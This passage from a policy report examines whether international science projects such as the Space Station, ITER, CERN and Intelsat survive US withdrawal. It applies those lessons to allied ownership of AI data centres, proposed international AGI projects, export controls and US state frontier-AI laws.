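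The law does much less to keep the partners together. Any of them can leave on one year's notice, under the clause reproduced in *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), from Japan's space agency, JAXA. If Canada leaves, it must give the United States the spare parts, drawings and software needed to keep using Canadian equipment such as the station's robotic arm. The United States has no such duty under the clause. European governments had wanted a formal agreement because each side was committing billions over many years, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014). But the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records France's declaration that its share of operating costs could not exceed what its national budget allowed.

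Presidents have changed their plans for the station without notice. In 2004 Bush made returning astronauts to the Moon the priority and downgraded the station without consulting the partners, Clinton's former science adviser told Physics Today. In 2006 NASA dropped plans to launch the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a $1.5 billion instrument from 16 countries, because finishing the station would take every remaining shuttle flight. The United States had paid only 5% of the instrument's cost. Congress ordered an extra flight in 2008, and the instrument was launched in 2011.

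In 2018 Trump proposed ending direct federal funding for the International Space Station by 2025, and Congress refused. In 2025 he proposed cutting the station's budget by about $500 million. That July the same Republicans who repealed the climate bank's founding law gave NASA $1.25 billion to run the station through 2029. Senator Ted Cruz, who pushed for the funding, represents Texas, where NASA controls the station.

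Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the station partnership in a different way. The head of Russia's space agency suggested that without Russian engines the station might fall on America or Europe. His successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. But Russia had no other station to send its cosmonauts to, and in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. NASA and the Russian agency also began flying each other's crew members, so that a problem with one country's spacecraft would not leave that country's half of the station without trained staff.

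ITER, too, still included Russia in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* explains that ITER's rules don't allow members to expel one another and that Russia supplies specialised parts, including a large magnet coil and devices for heating the fuel.

This kind of dependence can shrink over time. American astronauts needed Russian spacecraft to reach the station from 2011 until 2020, when SpaceX began carrying them. SpaceX and another American company have since shown that their cargo ships can also raise the station's orbit. Both developments made it easier for the United States to manage without Russia.

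### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, relies on the United States much less. Its member countries own it and pay most of its budget in proportion to their national incomes. The United States is not a member and has no vote. In 1997 it promised $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main accelerator, and according to Wagner it kept that promise. It spent much of the money on equipment from American laboratories and firms.

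CERN could have built the collider without that money. In 1994 its members approved a plan to install the magnets in two stages, which they could afford by themselves. After the United States, Japan and other non-members offered contributions, CERN decided in 1996 to build the whole machine at once. If the United States had then pulled out, CERN could still have finished the collider, but with a delay or a weaker machine for a few years.

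CERN has kept most of that independence. For its current upgrade, American laboratories are making about half of the strongest focusing magnets, and CERN is making the rest. If the American deliveries stopped, the upgrade would be delayed by years, but CERN already knows how to build the missing magnets.

CERN could also do without Russia, which had observer status and supplied equipment. CERN ended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine, while ITER signed a new cooperation agreement with a Russian institute in June 2026, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*. A laboratory that can do without any one outside contributor is safer from a hostile US president, but it has less leverage to persuade that president to keep the US involved.

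| | ITER | Space Station | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a US exit would break | Cooling, exhaust and other missing systems | Nearly everything | Upgrades and some experiments |
| Who can end the US role | The president, or Congress by withholding money | The president, or Congress by withholding money | The president, or Congress by withholding money |
| By what act | Written notice, or underpayment | Written notice, or underpayment | Ending an agreement, or underpayment |
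| How fast | One to two years by notice, or one budget | One year by notice, or one budget | One budget |
| Main cost to the US | Its unpaid share, and access to the reactor | The station itself | Access for American physicists |
| Who could sue in the US | American suppliers, over their own contracts | American suppliers, over their own contracts | American suppliers, over their own contracts |

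### The Superconducting Super Collider

The United States started the Super Collider in the 1980s as a national project to regain the lead in particle physics. Its ring was to run for 87 kilometres under Texas. The Energy Department later asked other governments for $1.7 billion, but they had had little say in the collider's design or location, and Europe was planning its own machine at CERN. Japan, the most likely large contributor, never committed to the project.

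By 1993 the expected cost of the Super Collider had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion. The government had spent $2 billion and dug more than a quarter of the tunnel. On 23 June the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, and the next day it voted 280 to 150 to stop the Super Collider. The Senate tried to save the accelerator, but Congress ended it in October. Texas, which had spent state money on it, got compensation but could not keep the project going.

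Foreign partners might not have saved the Super Collider. The $1.7 billion in foreign money would have covered only about 15% of the cost, and Congress was mainly worried about the deficit and the rising price. The space station already had signed agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada, yet it survived by only a single vote. Russia joined the project later that year, partly because Clinton wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. In 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station, so lawmakers may have cared at least as much about relations with Russia as about the station itself.

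### Sunk cost, interdependence and jobs

*Sunk cost* is money already spent, which politicians may not want to admit was wasted. *Technical interdependence* means no partner can run the facility without the others' parts. *Domestic jobs* give members of Congress a reason to fund a project whatever the president or the foreign partners think of it.

These explanations are hard to separate, because all of them often apply to the same project. When the United States left ITER in 1998, it had spent little, built no parts and created few jobs. By 2026 ITER had billions of dollars in American funding, a dozen American systems and suppliers in 46 states. In 1993 the space station also had the advantage over the Super Collider on every count, with about $10 billion already spent, foreign partners and work at NASA centres in several states.

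Sunk cost looks like the weakest explanation. Congress cancelled the Super Collider after $2 billion had been spent, because it could still avoid spending another $9 billion. Past spending probably protects a project most when little remains to be paid, but by then finishing may make sense regardless of what has already been spent. Other countries' spending matters even less in Washington. NASA took the partners' $1.5 billion instrument off the launch schedule when they had nearly finished it.

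The best evidence that interdependence keeps partners cooperating comes from Russia. American and European governments wanted to cut ties with Russia and had cut most of them, yet they kept working with it on the station and at ITER. Jobs might explain why the United States stayed in the station but not why it kept Russia there. But Russia's case doesn't closely resemble that of a president who wants to abandon the whole facility, because interdependence prevents partners from running the station alone, not from closing it.

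Jobs probably explain more about the budgets. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which authorised the United States to join ITER, required that American manufacturers make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. Most of the money therefore goes to American companies and laboratories. Congress gave ITER more than twice what Trump requested for fiscal 2026. When money ran short in 2016 and 2017, officials kept funding American-made parts and stopped sending cash to France. They may have wanted to protect American jobs, but late parts would also have delayed the reactor, so interdependence could explain the choice equally well. Jobs did not prevent the cut in 2007 either.

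Long survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each new president had an 80% chance of keeping the station, as in the invented example at the start, it would have had a 33% chance of lasting through five changes of president, so luck alone could explain its survival.

### Projects that few people remember

People who study joint projects tend to pick famous ones that survived. Suppose governments started 20 projects with interlocking parts and 20 without, and ten of each kind survived. Anyone who looked only at the ten survivors with interlocking parts would credit that design for their survival, even though projects without it survived just as often.

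Physics Today reported less famous cases in 2008. The budget deal that cut ITER also reduced American funding for research on the International Linear Collider, a planned accelerator, from an expected $60 million to $15 million. The Energy Department ended early a California experiment that had foreign partners, and NASA nearly abandoned a flying telescope it had spent 12 years developing with Germany. But the scientists interviewed rated American agencies highly on smaller joint projects, costing tens of millions of dollars or less, and noted that Britain had pulled out of the Linear Collider. Small projects may be safer because cutting them saves too little money to be worth the trouble.

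Europe's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover has lost two partners. NASA withdrew from the programme in 2012, and Europe turned to Russia to launch the rover and supply its landing platform. Europe ended that partnership after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the rover was built and ready to fly. In 2024 NASA agreed to provide a launch and braking engines. The Trump administration then tried to cancel NASA's role, but Congress funded it, according to Elbadil's *استمرار تعاون ناسا والوكالة الأوروبية في مسبار روزاليند فرانكلين*, and the launch is now due in 2028.

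NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was supposed to build the radar for EnVision, the European Space Agency's next mission to Venus. NASA has not announced that it is leaving the mission, but the European agency has become more cautious and is already arranging contracts for a radar made in Europe.

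## Allied ownership of AI computing centres

An ally could ask to own part of an AI data centre instead of relying on an American promise of computing power. If the building, the chips and a copy of the model are on its own soil, a new president can't take them back by sending a letter. But American companies design nearly all of the best AI chips, and a president can stop new sales in a day. The ally could keep using its old chips, but within a few years they would provide only a tiny fraction of the leading American site's computing power.

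### A laboratory modelled on CERN

Some researchers want governments to run a joint AI laboratory like CERN. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They worried that companies might not share their models fully, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

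*Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describes a more ambitious laboratory that might one day build systems as capable as any in the world. CFG would leave final control with the member countries, which would at first be those of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG had earlier suggested a computing budget of €35 billion over three years, according to its press release. The United States would have no vote, so no American election could close the laboratory or cut its budget.

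CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, under the convention printed in UK Treaty Series (1960). Under the exit clause in Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, a member can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, the same wait as at ITER. These rules would protect a European AI laboratory from a member's sudden departure but not from the loss of a supplier, and it would have to buy most of its chips from American companies.

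### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 as an international body to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States held about 60% of the votes at first, and the rules prevented new members from reducing its share below 50.5%, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought.

The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let the United States make routine decisions with its own majority, but not 14 important ones. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 percentage points, so Washington needed some European support. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain budgets, contracts or launches, the margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia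 and Japan together held exactly that share of the votes, so Europe alone could delay such a decision but not block it.

A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it already owed and a share of the future cost of existing contracts. The members owned the satellites in "undivided shares", so none could claim a particular satellite and take it when leaving.

In 1973 a permanent agreement gave ownership of the satellites to Intelsat itself. The agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, capped any member's votes on the board at 40% and let all but three governors pass a decision whatever their voting shares. The United States could therefore lose a vote even if two other governors sided with it. Members could still leave on three months' notice but lost their votes as soon as the notice arrived, according to the exit clause published by JAXA.

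Washington accepted this loss of control because it had wanted a quick agreement in 1964 and expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought notes that the US might refuse a similar deal on AI if it expected its lead to grow.

European countries owned shares of Intelsat but still depended on American rockets. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellites, called Symphonie, in the early 1970s, Washington agreed to launch them only if the two countries used them for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat. The experience helped persuade European governments to develop the Ariane rocket. Washington could use chips to exert the same kind of control over an AI consortium.

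### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the satellite model and describes the draft as a work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 calculations.

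The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that behaved responsibly, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. The founders' approval would then be the only check on US power, but the draft treaty text leaves it out.

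The draft also has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a country generally can't leave such a treaty unless the members intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It must then give 12 months' notice. A determined administration might still announce that it was leaving, even if the other members called it a breach.

Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks its word. Half the computing power would be outside the country. The leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt each model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them so that nobody could use them without the cooperation of six founders.

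### Who owns the sites in 2026

Nothing like either proposal exists yet. The largest projects linked to the United States are in the Gulf. G42, a technology company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, is building a campus there that it plans to expand to five gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, using Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

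In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and participating governments, buys supercomputers that public research centres host and run. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU has also opened "AI factories" for researchers and start-ups, but it capped computing investment at €400 million per factory. CFG estimated that this would buy and connect about 5,000 leading chips, while companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000. The EU's initiatives fall far short of a CERN for AI, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

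| | Buildings | Chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | G42 or the American operators, depending on the contract | OpenAI, for its own models |
| European public sites | Public research centres | EuroHPC and the host governments | Whoever trains the model |
| Intelsat for AGI (proposed) | The project or its contractors | The project or its contractors | The project, with the weights divided among the founders |

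The third arrangement in operation is Pax Silica, a partnership led by the State Department to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other AI inputs. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, the Hudson Institute (2026) reports. The European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece followed in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

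The Pax Silica declaration is a framework for coordinating policy, and signing it does not give a country a share in any data centre. It may therefore help a partner get chips while Washington approves of that partner. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes a separate statement, which 35 countries had signed by August. That statement favours growth over strict regulation, so a restraint pledge would fit awkwardly into it.

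### How Washington could cut off an allied site

If an ally owns a data centre full of American chips, a new US administration that wants to end the arrangement could proceed in four steps, none of which needs a new law.

1. *It stops sales of new chips.* The best chips have needed an export licence for the Gulf since 2023. Most European buyers don't need one, but the Commerce Department can impose the requirement by writing to the supplier. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 over sales to China and Russia, with immediate effect. Buying from a factory in Taiwan doesn't avoid the problem, because the rules can also cover chips made abroad with American technology.
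2. *It stops spare parts and software.* Replacement chips, network equipment and program updates can all need licences too. The site keeps working, but it loses machines as they break and no longer gets security fixes.
3. *American companies end their cloud contracts.* These contracts commonly let a supplier stop when the law forbids the service. If an American company runs the software that assigns work to the chips, the ally may find itself locked out of machines that it owns and that still work.
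4. *It orders Americans to stop helping.* The president can use sanctions to forbid American companies and citizens from dealing with the site. In October 2022 a new export rule restricted Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, and American suppliers began withdrawing their engineers within days.

The first two steps degrade a site slowly, while the last two can stop it within days if Americans operate it. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models took effect even faster, and export controls on a data centre would be as hard to challenge in court as that ban.

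A site run by the ally's own engineers, with software they can maintain themselves, is much safer than one run by an American company. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches, and an owner should buy chips only on the condition that they have no remote lock.

Contracts can also delay an order to suspend services. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This gives European customers a company with the legal standing and money to fight for them. Microsoft would still have to obey if it lost, but it said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could then continue the service.

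### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the programme to develop the F-35 fighter in 2002. It paid about $1.4 billion and planned to buy 100 jets, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It had also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system, although American officials warned for years that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out of the F-35 programme.

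Turkey had formally received its first jet at a ceremony in Texas a year earlier, but its jets were still in the United States for pilot training and never left. In December 2019 Congress barred their transfer for as long as Turkey kept the S-400. The US Air Force later bought eight of the jets built for Turkey. By late 2025 Turkey still had neither F-35s nor a refund.

The US expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme even though Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on replacing those suppliers, and it kept buying their parts for at least a year after the expulsion while it arranged replacements. The seven other foreign partners stayed in the programme. An ally that co-owns an AI computing centre likewise can't assume that the other owners will defend it.

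The case is an imperfect parallel because the United States had a serious security reason and the same president was in office before and after. But the legal position would have been just as weak if a new president had acted out of dislike for the programme.

Iran's experience shows the value of having the equipment at home. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution. The United States then cut off spare parts, but Iran kept some of the jets flying for more than 40 years by taking parts from other F-14s, making its own and smuggling in the rest.

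| | Turkey's F-35s | Gulf site that Americans run | European site that Europeans run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end access | The president, and Congress later made it hard to restore | The president | The president, for new equipment and updates |
| By what act | An announcement | A refused licence, or an order to the operator | A new licence requirement |
| How fast | Five days after the S-400 arrived | Days | Years, as the equipment ages |
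| Main cost to the US | Replacing Turkish suppliers | Lost chip sales and Gulf investment | Lost chip sales, and possible European retaliation |
| Who might sue in the US | The jets' manufacturer, though it did not | American operators and suppliers | American suppliers |

### Four years without new chips

Chips become outdated much faster than fighter jets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

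Suppose an allied site is as powerful as the leading American one when a hostile president takes office, and it gets no new equipment for the four-year term. The leading site's performance grows 2.5-fold each year, or about 39-fold over the term. The allied site therefore has 40% of the leader's performance after one year, 16% after two, 6.4% after three and 2.6% after four. If 5% of its working chips also fail each year, it ends the term at about 2.1%.

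The trend could slow, since each new leading site needs far more power and money than the last. But few allied sites would start out as large as the leading site. One that began at one-fifth of the leader's size would end the four years at about 1/195 of the leader's size.

The old site would become less competitive but might remain just as useful. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years as methods and hardware improve. The site's chips would not improve, so it would benefit only from better methods, and only if its operators could learn them. But it could still run hospital software or scientific models that worked well on the day of the breach.

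In the hypothetical bargain at the start, a partner with a data centre at home needed only a 29% chance that the United States would keep its word for the bargain to be worthwhile. If ageing chips reduce the value the partner keeps after a breach from 80 to 50, it needs a 50% chance. Ownership helps most in the first year or two, when the partner has to decide whether to restart its own programme.

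The partner could gain more time by stockpiling spare parts and agreeing on early deliveries. It could also use chips from more than one supplier, although a second American supplier would face the same export rules. European chips might one day reduce that dependence, as Ariane reduced Europe's dependence on American rockets, but the partner would need them before the breach.

### Copies abroad and restraint at home

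A model copy held abroad is also hard for Washington to take back. Under Forethought's plan, six of the eight other founders could unlock the weights without American consent if they also had the full encrypted file and enough chips to run the model. The copy would become outdated, though, and would be worth guarding only while it was clearly better than models anyone can download.

Encryption protects the weights less once the model is running, because the computers have to decrypt them to use them. A country that controls the building might copy the weights at that point. Special hardware can make this harder, but Forethought proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible".

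Allied ownership would not make the United States limit AI training at home. If an American company broke the limit on training, enforcing it would take a two-thirds vote, which the other members couldn't reach without American votes. They could use the kill switches, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, where a determined administration could disconnect the switches first. It might also use its own access to shut down the allied half.

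The allies would have one stronger threat, because American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Forethought suggests that countries in this supply chain could threaten to stop deliveries. But its plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so the founders could not directly control the supply of finished chips. Withholding new ASML machines would work slowly, because the factories already have many of them, and it would hurt the allies' own companies.

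Co-ownership therefore suits benefit-sharing pledges much better than restraint pledges, which would still need an American law whose penalties apply regardless of votes within the project.

### Does sharing computing power spread the danger?

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI resources may give more people access to dangerous capabilities. A powerful data centre can train a model that helps design weapons as easily as one that helps doctors. Each additional country also brings more staff, more buildings and more chances for a spy to steal a model. One reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, "if not impossible", to stop the technology from spreading under a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable.

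Governments can share computing power without giving every partner full access. Forethought would limit full access to a small group of countries with experience of handling secrets together, and offer other countries restricted use of the models. Inspectors from several countries could check what a shared site was training, which they can't do at a secret national one. If the offer also persuades other countries to stop building their own frontier systems, the number of dangerous projects may fall.

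This reply is convincing for a site that runs approved models under joint inspection. It is much weaker for copies of a model's weights, since one theft could put the model permanently beyond anyone's control. It also assumes inspectors could recognise forbidden training, which developers might disguise as ordinary use.

Having American operators run computing centres in the Gulf makes it easier to keep the chips away from China, but it also lets Washington shut the centres down quickly, which makes the arrangement less durable. Dennis and colleagues add that a powerful country can use shared benefits to pressure the recipients on other matters. A reasonable compromise would give the ally ownership of the chips and control over daily operations, with inspectors from several countries on site. The inspectors could halt a training run that broke the agreed limits, but neither they nor Washington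 could shut down the hospital and research services running on the same machines.

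## State governments acting together: climate, health and AI laws

A restraint pledge needs an American law that binds the companies building AI, and a state legislature can pass one without the president's consent. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. States have also taken over small parts of two international commitments, one on climate change and one on disease, that Donald Trump abandoned. California, New York and Illinois elect their governors midway through a presidential term, so a new president faces governors already in office.

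### The US Climate Alliance

When Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of Washington, New York and California responded by founding the US Climate Alliance. Its 24 governors now represent about 55% of the American population and 60% of the economy. According to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2026), they have promised to cut their combined net greenhouse gas emissions from 2005 levels by 26–28% by 2025, 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035. These targets copy the national targets that Barack Obama and Joe Biden set.

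By 2023 the members had cut their emissions by 24%, according to a U.S. Climate Alliance update (2025). The Alliance puts the cut by 2024 at "nearly a quarter", which left the 2025 target within reach. The 2030 target looks much harder, because members would have to cut about 25 percentage points in six years, or more than 4 a year, and they have averaged about 1.3 a year since 2005.

The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that US emissions in 2025 were 18% below the 2005 level, so the alliance's members have cut emissions by more than the national average. But 12 of the 18 years of cuts up to 2023 came before the alliance existed, and states that were already switching to cleaner electricity were probably more likely to join, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the alliance itself achieved. The alliance also can't take the US seat at climate talks, and private donors, not the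 alliance, stepped in to cover US dues to the UN climate body.

Any governor can withdraw their state from the U.S. Climate Alliance by announcing it. Republican governors withdrew Montana in 2021 and Nevada in 2023, each within a year of replacing a Democrat. State laws are harder to undo. In September 2025 California's legislature extended the state's carbon market to 2045, and a new governor would need legislators' votes to end it.

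### California's carbon market with Quebec

California and Quebec each cap total emissions and require companies to hold permits for what they emit. Since 2014 the two governments have accepted each other's permits, so companies can trade them across the border. In October 2019 Trump's Justice Department sued to end this link. It claimed that California was pursuing "an independent foreign policy" and weakening the federal government's position in climate negotiations, according to Legal Planet's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Cap-and-Trade Lawsuit Against California* (2020). Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Dismisses Federal Challenge to California’s Cap-and-Trade Linkage to Quebec Program* lists four constitutional grounds for the suit and reports that the government pursued three of them to a ruling.

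Two of these came from the text of the Constitution. It forbids states to enter a "treaty, alliance, or confederation". The *Compact Clause* lets them make lesser agreements with each other or with foreign governments, but only if Congress consents. Since 1893 the Supreme Court has read the clause as covering only agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Read literally, it would also require Congress to approve an agreement between Maine and New Brunswick to share a fire engine.

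On 12 March 2020 Judge William Shubb rejected both arguments. The agreement with Quebec created no joint regulator with powers of its own, and each side could change its own rules or leave. Ontario had joined the market in January 2018, elected a new government in June, and left in July. California's freedom to leave helped make the agreement lawful, but it also means a foreign partner can't rely on such an agreement for long.

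The remaining ground was *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law or federal foreign policy. Two Supreme Court cases set the limits here:

- In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts. Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them as he negotiated. The state law gave him less to bargain with.
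- In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), California had ordered insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. Bill Clinton's administration had signed agreements with European governments to settle Holocaust claims through voluntary funds. By five votes to four, the Court held that this policy displaced the California law, although the agreements did not say so and Congress had passed no statute against it.

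*Garamendi* matters more for AI because the California law in that case required only disclosure, as most state laws on frontier AI do. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court treated *Garamendi* as a narrow ruling about settling legal claims, and refused to let George W. Bush override Texas law with a memorandum.

Legal Planet (2020) reports that the Justice Department argued the carbon market obstructed both the UN climate convention and Trump's plan to leave the Paris Agreement. Shubb rejected this argument too on 17 July, because he found no clear federal policy that the market contradicted. A lawyer writing on JD Supra agreed with him but "wouldn't bet" on the Supreme Court doing the same. The government appealed in September 2020, but the Biden administration dropped the appeal the next year, so no higher court ruled on the case.

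A president who withdrew from an AI pledge could try the same argument against a state law that kept the pledge's limits in place. The argument would probably fail if the president had only withdrawn, as it did in Judge Shubb's court. It would be stronger if the president had signed a new agreement with another government that promised looser rules. States can reduce the risk by writing laws that treat every developer alike and do not name a foreign country.

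### States in the World Health Organization's outbreak network

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice. The next day California became the first state to join the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom meets with World Health Organization Director-General*, 2026). The WHO coordinates this network of more than 360 technical institutions, which send staff and supplies to outbreaks (Arab News, *California joins UN health network following US departure from WHO*, 2026). Illinois joined on 3 February, and New York State, Colorado, Washington, Hawaii and New York City have also joined.

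According to the Washington Governor's Office's *Washington joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, members get early warnings of outbreaks, technical help, training and emergency support. WRVO's *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (2026) describes a weekly call on health emergencies that federal officials used to join and that a California official now gets up at five in the morning to attend.

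This replaces some of the information the country lost, at little cost, but it does not replace WHO membership. States can't vote on the WHO's budget or rules, and only national governments can join the treaty that requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The states also have not replaced the money that the federal government paid as the WHO's largest government donor, and federal officials still run the quarantine stations at American airports.

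States could join a similar network for AI incidents. If a hostile administration stopped sharing safety reports with allies, California could pass on what its law requires companies to disclose, within limits that protect trade secrets and security. The allies would still learn nothing about the federal government's own systems.

### What the frontier AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general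 can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely, so the two laws have the same size thresholds and the same duty to publish a safety plan. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in its financial regulator to oversee them, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill legislators first passed also banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

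The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" to these two laws. The similarity lets companies write one safety plan for several states. It also gives a foreign partner some protection, because if one state repealed its law, the others would still require much the same disclosures.

But neither the California nor the New York law limits how powerful a model may be. A company largely sets its own thresholds and can narrow its commitments, as OpenAI did in the framework it published in May for the California law.

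Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). This rule alone might lead a developer to hold back a dangerous model, but victims can invoke the rule only after harm has occurred.

### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to deny the states on the list part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agreed to leave such laws unenforced while the grant lasted.

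An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, a president normally needs an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force did not in itself change any company's obligations. The funding conditions are also open to challenge, and a state that loses a grant can easily show standing to sue. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised that condition.

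The administration has had more success with pressure than in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill much like California's law. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a June primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

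Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, before any court had ruled or the original law had taken effect. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

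The Justice Department argued that Colorado was compelling discrimination, a claim that would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In August it also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of real people, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. xAI based that suit on free speech, an argument that is a more serious threat to the frontier laws because they compel companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies describe how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A state could answer that test results and incident reports are facts about a product rather than opinions on a contested subject.

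The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Even if adopted, the statement would not bind judges. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), neither the commission's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling by 29 November 2026.

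The Justice Department announced on 5 November that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would absorb the old one. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* describes the new task force's main job as coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, so suing states may become a lower priority.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress can override state AI laws, which Trump's order can't do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. A House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year ban (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, and Fiefia later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

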